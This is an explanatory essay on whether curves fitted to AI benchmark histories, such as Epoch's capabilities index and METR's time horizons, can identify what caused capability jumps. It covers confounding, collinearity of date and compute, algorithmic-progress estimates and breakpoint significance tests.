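# Can curves fitted to AI benchmark histories show what caused a jump in capability?

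## What is a growth-curve fit, and what would it mean for one to show a cause?

A growth-curve fit is a curve fitted to the test scores of successive AI models as a function of time. People use these curves to measure how fast models are improving and to guess how well they will score in a year or two. They also use them to explain why progress sped up or slowed down. When a curve bends around the time AI companies changed something about training, people attribute the bend to that change.

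Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score to date rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then to the end of 2025. It notes that the speed-up "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The subtitle of a later Epoch AI report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), describes the acceleration as "driven by reasoning models", though the body of the report qualifies this with "seemingly". This causal claim needs more support than the earlier observation about timing, because two things can coincide without one driving the other.

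### From test scores to a benchmark history

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark history is the scores of successive models, arranged by release date. These scores rarely come from one laboratory using one procedure. Some of the scores in Epoch's collection come from its own evaluations, which use a consistent set-up. Others come from outside sources, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that these generally do not run every model in the same scaffold (the software around a model that gives it the task and lets it use tools). Two neighbouring scores in a history can therefore differ just because the models were tested differently.

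A single benchmark is also useful for only a short time. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, AI systems solved 4.4% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench in 2023 and 71.7% a year later. Once scores approach the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates better models from worse ones. The same problem occurs at the bottom. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on the very hard FrontierMath problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Because a benchmark separates models only in the middle of its range, a steady climb in capability produces an S-shaped curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. The floor and ceiling need not be 0% and 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%.

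Most fits then discard the bulk of the history and keep only the frontier series, the models that each set a new record when released. For the 2024 case, Epoch AI started with 149 models and kept 17, which is few points for fitting a bent line with four adjustable parameters. Small and cheap models drop out, and so do models that narrowly miss a record. In the data Epoch AI published in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 enters the series in June with a score of 162.48, but Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.59 in July, is left out, even though the two scores' margins of error overlap almost completely. A frontier series also slightly favours lucky results, because a model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to count as a record.

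Even the full history doesn't include every model. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI tends to evaluate frontier models first, so its coverage of smaller models is spottier.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To follow progress for longer than one benchmark lasts, researchers have to join several together. The ECI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. In the version that Epoch AI now uses, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is a logistic function of the gap between capability and difficulty, times the slope:

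$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; at 150 it should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 15 points a year, frontier models go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about ten months.

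A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by searching for the values that best reproduce the table of scores. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark let the program place the two on the same scale. The program uses only the table, not release dates, computing budgets or company names, so any pattern that the ECI shows over time was not built into the formula.

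The units are a convention, which Epoch AI sets so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It calls absolute slopes on this scale meaningless, but relative changes in slope are informative. An earlier fit by Ho and colleagues, in different units, had the frontier rising by 0.352 a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year after. Those rates are very different from 8 and 15, but the slope ratios (the rate after the bend divided by the rate before it) are similar, at 1.95 for that fit and 1.85 for this one.

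The scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.19, with a 90% interval from about 121 to 130, which is wider than a year of progress at the old pace. A single score per model doesn't show how its ability varies by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

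### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, starts from human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on tasks that ran from picking out a shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to rewriting a trading program for speed (8 hours). Where no human time was available, researchers estimated one. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. The formula resembles that of the ECI:

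$$p_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled human, while $h$ and $\beta$ are specific to the AI model. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The parameter $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ this is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

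The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how well models do on it. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, as the critique *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out. METR's suite has since grown to about 230 tasks, and according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often leaves a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The suite also has too few very long tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

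Time horizons grow by multiplication, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, so researchers fit curves to their logarithm. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms and found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. By that estimate, 8 points a year is a doubling about every seven months, and 15 points a year is a doubling about every four months.

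### The curves

Once each model has a score $y$ and a date $t$, the researcher picks a family of curves and uses a program to find the curve in it that best fits the points, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. Five families matter most.

| Curve | Equation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $y = a + bt$ | Gains the same amount every year |
| Broken line | $y = a + bt + d \cdot \max(0,\ t - t^*)$ | Slope changes from $b$ to $b + d$ at the breakpoint $t^*$, with no jump |
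| S-curve | $y = L / (1 + e^{-k(t - t_m)})$ | Starts flat, is steepest at $t_m$, flattens towards the ceiling $L$ |
| Exponential | $y = a + b e^{ct}$ | The yearly gain itself grows by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Gains grow so fast that the curve reaches infinity at the date $t_0$ |

The S-curve suits percentages, which have a ceiling. The others suit open-ended scales such as the ECI. Epoch AI compared them in 2026, along with a quadratic, a power law, a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. If $y$ is the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means that the horizon in minutes grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that it grows double-exponentially.

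The broken line in the table has to be continuous, so it can change slope at a breakpoint but can't jump. A data series can do either. In a level shift, it jumps once and then continues at the old rate. In a slope change, it doesn't jump, but its rate is different from then on. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year. After a level shift of 5 points, it stays 5 points above its old path. If its slope instead changes to 15 points a year, it is 7 points above the old path after one year and 21 after three. A training method that improves every model by a fixed amount would produce a level shift, and one that lets developers improve their models at a faster rate from then on would produce a slope change.

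With few points, a one-off jump is hard to tell apart from a faster trend, and a curve that allows only one will make the other look like it. The fit behind the figures of 8 and 15 used connected straight segments, which cannot show a jump. If the frontier had jumped once, the fit could only have made the later segment steeper. Using separate lines, which allow both, Epoch AI's 2026 report found a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend roughly two to three times as fast.

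### What a cause would be

None of these equations includes a variable for the training method. Saying that a training choice caused a gain means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the developer had chosen differently and changed nothing else. For one model, the effect of reasoning training is its score minus the score it would have got without that training. For the field as a whole, the effect is the observed frontier minus the frontier we would have had without reasoning training. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so it has to be estimated.

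Extending the earlier segment of a broken-line fit gives one possible estimate of what scores would have been without reasoning training. If that line continues at 8.3 points a year from April 2024, it is about 12 points below the fitted curve by the end of 2025. This gap is the effect of reasoning training only if the old pace would otherwise have continued and nothing else happened to change it. The scores cannot confirm either condition.

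A gardener measures her tomato plants every week. In May the weather warms up, which reminds her to start feeding them, and from then on they grow twice as fast, so her chart has a clear bend in it. Warmth is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause (the feeding) and the outcome (the growth), so the two move together whether or not one causes the other. The feed may account for all, half or none of the extra growth, and the heights would be the same in each case. Measuring more often or more precisely would not help her find out how much the feed contributed.

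She lacks identification, which means that the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for the causal effect. She could get it by tossing a coin for each plant and feeding only the plants that get heads. Warmth would then reach fed and unfed plants alike, so with enough plants, the difference in growth would be due to the feed. She could also get it by assumption, for instance that a warm May adds as much growth as it did in earlier years, but her answer would then be only as good as that assumption.

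The ECI also has a small identification problem. Ho and colleagues point out that doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. A convention about units solves this, and the choice of convention doesn't affect anything substantive, but there is no similar convention for dividing credit between two causes.

In AI development, the possible causes of a jump tend to arrive together. Epoch AI lists three changes that came within the same few months: developers let models spend more computation on each answer, they used more reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the later stages of training, and models began to write out their reasoning. An older form of the problem concerns algorithmic progress, which is improvement in what a given amount of training compute achieves. Training compute has grown while algorithms have improved,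 which, as Ho and colleagues note, makes it hard to attribute gains to either.

### Three claims

When someone writes that reasoning models bent the curve in 2024, the sentence contains three claims, and each needs its own support.

One claim is that the curve has a bend, which is a claim about its shape. A researcher defends it by showing that a curve with a change of pace describes the scores more accurately than a curve without one or, better still, predicts new scores more accurately.

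Another question is when the bend happened, which can stay open even after everyone accepts that there was one. Epoch AI placed it in April 2024 for the ECI and in October 2024 for the time horizon. OpenAI released the first reasoning models between those dates, in September.

The last question is what produced the change. A better-fitting curve is of limited use here, because the evidence has to concern models or developers that went without the supposed cause. The gardener may know the exact day growth doubled and still have no idea what the feed did. The feed may also have had an effect that her chart doesn't reveal. If the soil was running out of nutrients, the feed may only have kept the plants growing at their old rate, and her chart would show a straight line all summer. Similarly, a training method that maintained a pace that would otherwise have slowed leaves no bend in the curve,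 so anyone who looks for causes only at bends will miss it.

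## Can time itself be a cause of capability?

A growth-curve fit has one explanatory variable, the release date $t$, and its equation makes capability $y$ rise with that date. The date stands in for what developers do as the years pass, such as buying more chips, gathering better data and finding better algorithms. Nobody who fits these curves believes that time itself raises capability. Using the date in place of these inputs often does no harm in a forecast, but it causes trouble in an explanation because those inputs have grown together.

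### Why a date can't be a cause

If no developer added a chip, collected new data or had a new idea for a year, no model would improve. Holding a finished model for six months before releasing it is about as close as anyone can come to changing only the date. The model's point on the chart moves half a year to the right, but its capability and score stay the same. Developing the model in a different year would change its score, but it would also change the chips, data and published research available.

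In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland made this kind of manipulation the test of a cause. Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise makes sense only if someone could, at least in principle, apply or withhold the supposed cause. Doubling the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) in a training run and adding reasoning training both pass this test, but belonging to the year 2025 does not.

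Developmental psychologists have the same problem with age. Age predicts the size of a child's vocabulary well, but researchers can't assign a child an age. Joachim Wohlwill argued in *The Age Variable in Psychological Research* (1970) that psychologists should use age as a dimension along which to describe change, rather than treat it like the dose of a drug. The shape of the curve then becomes the thing to explain. Time in a benchmark history can be treated the same way.

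A training run lasts months and a chip factory takes years to build, but the process matters rather than the time it takes, because people can speed it up or slow it down. A training run lasts months because of how many chips the developer has, and with more chips it would finish sooner.

A time term in a regression is the growth that the other variables don't explain, spread evenly over the years. It has a value and a confidence interval, but it measures the effect of whatever the researcher left out. Economists have long worked with a similar remainder. In 1957 Robert Solow took the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949, subtracted what additional capital could account for, and had about seven eighths left over. He called this "technical change", which covered anything that altered what given inputs could produce. A year earlier Moses Abramovitz had called a similar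 remainder a "measure of our ignorance". Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. They subtract the growth in capability that training compute would explain and attribute the rest to algorithms.

### What the date is good for

The date is a useful variable because researchers nearly always know it. Other inputs are often unreported. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected over 400 models for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* but could use only about 60% of them, because the rest lacked necessary details such as the number of parameters or the size of the training set. Data quality and engineering skill have no agreed measure. If such inputs improve steadily, the date can represent them. Leaving it out would be worse, because the regression would then attribute their contribution to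 whichever measured input was also rising.

The date also predicts well while the inputs behind it keep their pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if one of them, compute, slowed down. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms. Developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Under these assumptions the rate of algorithmic progress soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

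$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma \left( g_{\text{training}} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_{\text{experiments}} \right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, $\lambda$ describes how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate $g$, the horizon's growth rate is a constant multiple of $g$. The horizon then follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart against the date, and the slope reflects how fast companies were adding compute. If $g$ halves, the slope halves too, but a curve already fitted to dates still predicts the old slope.

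Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033. Extending the historical trend instead gives 2029. Both forecasts fit the past data equally well because compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues' model makes the strong assumption that only compute limits algorithmic research, so additional researchers (human or AI) would make no difference. They tested one of its predictions on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose developers trained models of several sizes with the same algorithms. Within a family, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of family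 and benchmark got its own starting level. But the line levelled off somewhat at the top, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and they don't regard two families as decisive.

### The year as a stand-in for algorithms

Researchers have used the date in a more ambitious way, to measure how fast algorithms improve. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for models that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their formula for a model's effective compute, in logarithms, contains a term for the year alongside the term for actual compute:

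$$\text{effective compute} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}} (\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \log(\text{compute})$$

Dividing one coefficient by the other converts years into compute. If a year of progress raises accuracy as much as doubling compute does, a year of better algorithms has halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that this halving took about nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Their formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, because they had too few models from each year to estimate yearly rates. They warn against reading the constant rate as a finding.

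Two years later Ho and colleagues carried the method over to language models. They worked with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. An existing formula gives the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training data $D$. They multiplied each by a factor that grows with the date, as if better algorithms gave developers more of both:

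$$L = E + A\,(N e^{p t})^{-\alpha} + B\,(D e^{q t})^{-\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, $p$ and $q$ are the yearly rates at which algorithms improve the use of parameters and data, and $E$ is the loss that no model can get below. Fitted to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3). Over nine years, such a rate would make algorithms about 22,000 times more efficient. The 2024 study presents this last figure with caution, because no pair of models in its data shows a gain of even 10,000 times, and some innovations may help large models much more than small ones.

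The year term also includes the effects of changes other than better algorithms. Better training data lowers the loss, and the term doesn't separate this from better use of the same data. It would also include any gains from researchers choosing more favourable ways of running the test over time, although Ho and colleagues think the improvement is too large for that to explain. Some of the roughly 90 versions of the formula they tried let the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change over time, so that the benefit of a new algorithm depends on the size of the model. These versions predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred one, so the data gave little reason to choose between every model gaining the same factor each year and large models gaining more.

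### One trend, many explanations

The *Rosetta Stone* paper on combining benchmarks contains the simplest version of such a regression. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues use just two variables to explain a model's capability score $C_m$, its training compute $F_m$ and its release date $Y$, counted from the earliest date in the data, $Y_0$:

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b\,(Y - Y_0)$$

The coefficient $k$ is how much capability rises for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, and $b$ is how much it rises in a year at fixed compute. The estimate of $b$ is 0.37 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.46. For scale, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{b/k}$ each year, which is about 20, with an interval from 7 to 40. These figures imply a $k$ of about 0.12.

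Now suppose that compute had grown by exactly a factor of 5 every year, with no exceptions. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so after $n$ years the logarithm of compute is $1.61n$ above where it began. Counting capability from the same starting point, the regression becomes

$$C = k \times 1.61\,n + b\,n = (1.61\,k + b)\,n$$

Only the sum in brackets affects the fit. It is $0.19 + 0.37 = 0.56$ when $k = 0.12$ and $b = 0.37$, and $0.56 + 0 = 0.56$ when $k = 0.35$ and $b = 0$. Both pairs give the same line, so no statistical test could distinguish them. But the first pair implies that algorithms make compute about 20 times more productive every year, while the second implies that they contribute nothing. A $k$ of 0.40 with a $b$ of −0.08 would fit just as well, and would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

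Statisticians call this collinearity, which means that two explanatory variables move together so closely that the data can't separate their effects. Real compute budgets don't follow the calendar exactly, and all the information about $k$ and $b$ comes from the exceptions. A model that uses ten times the normal compute for its date should score 0.28 above the trend if $k = 0.12$ and 0.81 above if $k = 0.35$, a difference that might be detectable. The fewer and smaller such exceptions are, the less certain the estimates. If $r$ is the correlation between the date and the logarithm of compute, the standard error of each coefficient is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. That factor is 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99.

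Ho and colleagues name this correlation as the regression's weakness and use the regression only to check their main method. That method estimates $k$ from models within one family, where the developer used the same algorithms and data for every size, so differences in capability should come from compute. They then hold $k$ at that value and estimate $b$ from the growth at the frontier that compute doesn't explain. In a third variant, they take $k$ from the slope of capability against compute across all models, ignoring the date.

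| Where $k$ comes from | $k$ | $b$ per year | Yearly gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on compute and date together | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× (7 to 40) |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× (1 to 50 across the families) |
| All models, ignoring the date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) |

Ignoring the date makes $k$ too high, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit then attributes the gains from both to compute. The family method avoids this, but the three Llama generations give different values of $k$ (0.18, 0.20 and 0.12). Ho and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the regression and the family method give broadly similar results, but the reassurance is modest because a range from 1 to 50 is compatible with almost any result.

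### Who decides how much compute to use

The exceptions to the trend are informative only if they are unrelated to the quality of a developer's algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they probably are related. The year term in the 2024 formula, taken literally, implies that all developers in a given year have the same algorithms, so Anthropic, xAI and a university group would all get the same performance from the same resources. If some developers have better algorithms, and they decide how far to scale up after seeing how those algorithms perform in small trials, then resources are correlated with unobserved algorithm quality, and the regression attributes the effect of one to the other.

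The error can go in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the regression attributes part of the algorithms' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer with excellent algorithms might beat its rivals on a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for more data, in which case the regression overestimates algorithmic progress.

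Whitfill simulated both cases, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ in the simulation, so the useful result is that a moderate correlation can move the estimate far from the true rate.

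One clue suggests that the regression overestimates the rate of progress, $q$. Controlled experiments that keep the algorithms fixed give an exponent on data, $\beta$ in the formula for loss, of around 0.37, while the 2024 study's estimate is around 0.04. The regression calculates $q$ by dividing the effect it attributes to the date by $\beta$, so a $\beta$ that is nine times too small makes $q$ nine times too large. Whitfill presents this as only a first pass. The 2024 study attributes its low exponent to the scale of the models in its data, and there may be other explanations.

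### Testing old algorithms against new ones

One can train models with old and new algorithms and compare the results, instead of inferring the algorithms' value from dates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out where the 22,000-fold gain had come from. They measured gains in compute-equivalent terms, where an algorithm has a gain of 2 over another if it reaches the same performance with half the compute.

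They began with ablations, experiments that take a modern design and change one component at a time. The design was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. For each variant they measured how much compute it took to bring the loss down to 5.3. Every gain was below 2:

- The modern activation function, SwiGLU, gained a factor of 1.17 over the older GeLU.
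- The rotary method of encoding word positions gained 1.44 over the original one.
- A change in the type and placement of normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, gained up to 1.87.
- The AdamW optimizer gained 1.67 over plain gradient descent.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

The components also saved less compute together than their separate gains would predict. Relative to an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer arrived in 2017, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the complete modern transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute when measured directly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that swapping one part exaggerates its contribution because the parts around it don't fit, much as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

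For some improvements they didn't test, they used rough figures from other people's work: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a small-scale total of about 76, which is still short of 22,000 by a factor of about 290.

The next experiments looked for that factor in scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers (with four components returned to early versions) at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters. For each type they fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute $C$:

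$$L - 1.9 = A\, C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below. The exponent $\alpha$, which measures how quickly loss falls toward that limit as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, so the refinements between them reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows. Setting the power laws for the modern transformer and the LSTM equal shows that the transformer's advantage rises in proportion to $C^{1 - 0.067/0.093}$, or $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in $C$. Within the range of the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4.

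The measured efficiency gain more than tripled between those two points, although the same two algorithms were compared at both and only the compute budget differed. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a year term in a fitted curve would attribute a gain that depends on compute to the passage of time. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that much of the progress others measured as steady discovery may have come from steadily growing compute budgets.

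They extended their power laws to a typical 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which gave a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360 times. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data contributes 3.7, and all the improvements that work equally well at every size contribute 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 might come from data selection or many small innovations.

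Most of that total is extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight older graphics processors and used about $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per model, so the 2023 compute budget is about 100,000 times larger. The factor of 3.7 comes from published formulas, with no new training runs, and assumes that developers followed a recipe from 2020 and then switched to the better one from 2022. The value for mixture-of-experts designs comes from the literature. The dates come from the compute trend, so "2023" means the budget that a notable model would normally have had by then.

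The result is also very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap by 25% in each direction, keeping the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the 22,000 they set out to explain, but it is wide enough to include many other values. The share due to scale was less sensitive and stayed above half in all their variations. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

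In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's gain, by adding a constant factor for transformers to a formula that already had a year term. At a budget of $10^{22}$ operations, they got 6.6, with an interval from 3.2 to 28.2, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352. Part of the difference may come from the year term. Transformers became common as budgets were rising, so an advantage that grows with compute would appear in that formula as general progress over time.

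If gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the same models' advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

None of this means that ideas were unimportant. Somebody had to invent the transformer, and without it the extra compute would have gone into networks that made poorer use of it. The two inputs needed each other, and an equation that adds a compute term to a time term has no place for that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a deliberately extreme model to show what can go wrong. Let $A$ be the quality of algorithms, $T$ training compute and $C$ capability. The usual assumption is $C = A \cdot T$, so researchers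 calculate $A$ as $C/T$. Suppose the truth were

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

so that better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Once algorithms are ahead of compute, capability equals $T^2$. A researcher who divides by $T$ then gets $T$ as the answer and reports it as algorithmic progress, when it is the growth of compute counted a second time.

The two equations make conflicting predictions for a year in which compute doesn't grow. Ho and colleagues infer from their family method that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units, roughly half its usual pace. In the extreme model, it would eventually stop rising. The benchmark histories behind these estimates can't show which equation is right, because they come from a period in which frontier compute kept growing.

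## How can one tell that a trend has really bent?

Before looking for the cause of a bend, a researcher has to show that a broken line fits the scores better than a straight line by more than chance would explain. A broken line always fits at least as well, because a straight line is a broken line with two equal slopes. The improvement expected by chance is harder to calculate when researchers choose the date of the bend from the same scores, as they usually do.

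### Searching for the breakpoint

Nobody knows the date of the break, so the program tries fitting a broken line with the break at many different dates and keeps the date that fits best. If the date were known, fitting the line would be an ordinary regression.

Epoch AI searched the ECI this way. The index's 17 record-setting models run from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates in the middle 80% of that range, since a break near either end would leave very few models in one segment. For each date, it fitted the best pair of connected line segments and added up the squared errors. The total was smallest for 8 April 2024.

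Only six of the 17 models came out before that date, and three of those came out within eight weeks of one another. Much of the evidence for a bend comes from a single flat year. The best score barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (125.8) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.6), then climbed to 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The error range for GPT-4's score is 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than the later climb to o1.

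### The price of extra parameters

A common way to decide whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For $n$ models, $k$ parameters and a sum of squared errors $RSS$,

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{RSS}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

Lower is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with every parameter. The broken line has two more parameters than the straight line, the change in slope and the date of the change, so it has the lower BIC only if

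$$n \ln\!\left(\frac{RSS_{\text{straight}}}{RSS_{\text{broken}}}\right) > 2 \ln n$$

With 15 models, the right-hand side is 5.42. Dividing by 15 and taking the exponential gives 1.43, so the straight line's squared error must be at least 1.43 times the broken line's, which means the broken line has to cut the squared error by about 30%. With 50 models, a cut of 14% would be enough, because chance improvements shrink as data accumulates.

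In Epoch AI's comparison, the broken line has the better BIC, at 47.0 against 50.4 for the straight line. These values imply that the broken line cut the squared error by about 42%. With 17 models, a cut of 28% would have been enough to give it the better BIC. Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence for the broken line. Someone who had thought the two shapes equally likely should now give it a probability of about 85%. The broken line explains 96.5% of the variation in the scores, only slightly more than the roughly 94% that these figures imply for the straight line.

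### What the search costs

BIC penalizes the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which is too small a penalty for a search over many dates. Noise around a perfectly straight trend will look like a bend somewhere, so a researcher who tries every date and keeps the best is more likely to find a false bend than one who tests a single date chosen in advance. The usual statistical tables don't cover such a search, because if there is no bend, there is no true date to estimate.

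Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the best result of such a search behaves when nothing has changed. A correction that Andrews (2003) published under the same title gives more accurate thresholds. A straight trend with noise should exceed the ones below only 5% of the time:

| Dates searched | One coefficient may change | Two coefficients may change |
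|---|---|---|
| Only the midpoint | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 70% of the series | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 | 12.17 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The left-hand side of the BIC inequality above is one version of the statistic that these thresholds apply to. For Epoch AI's 17 models, it is about 9.1. If Epoch AI had fixed the date of the bend in advance, about one straight trend in 400 would produce a value that high by chance. But Epoch AI searched the middle 80% of the dates and let one coefficient change, so the threshold is 9.11. The proportion is therefore closer to one in 20, which makes the evidence for a bend borderline.

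Andrews's thresholds are only a rough guide here. A connected line is less flexible than the breaks he considered, which makes 9.11 too strict. But he derived the values for long series, so with 17 models they are probably too lenient. BIC is more lenient still, with a threshold of only 5.7 for 17 models. According to Andrews's table, a straight trend would exceed 7.58 10% of the time, so noise alone would pass the BIC threshold more often than that.

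*Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that these thresholds perform poorly when an explanatory variable is highly persistent, meaning that each value is close to the last, or when some observations are noisier than others. Benchmark histories have both problems, because a date is about as persistent as a variable can be and the early ECI scores are much less certain than the recent ones. The paper recommends a bootstrap, which uses the data's own errors to simulate many series without a break and records how high the statistic gets in them.

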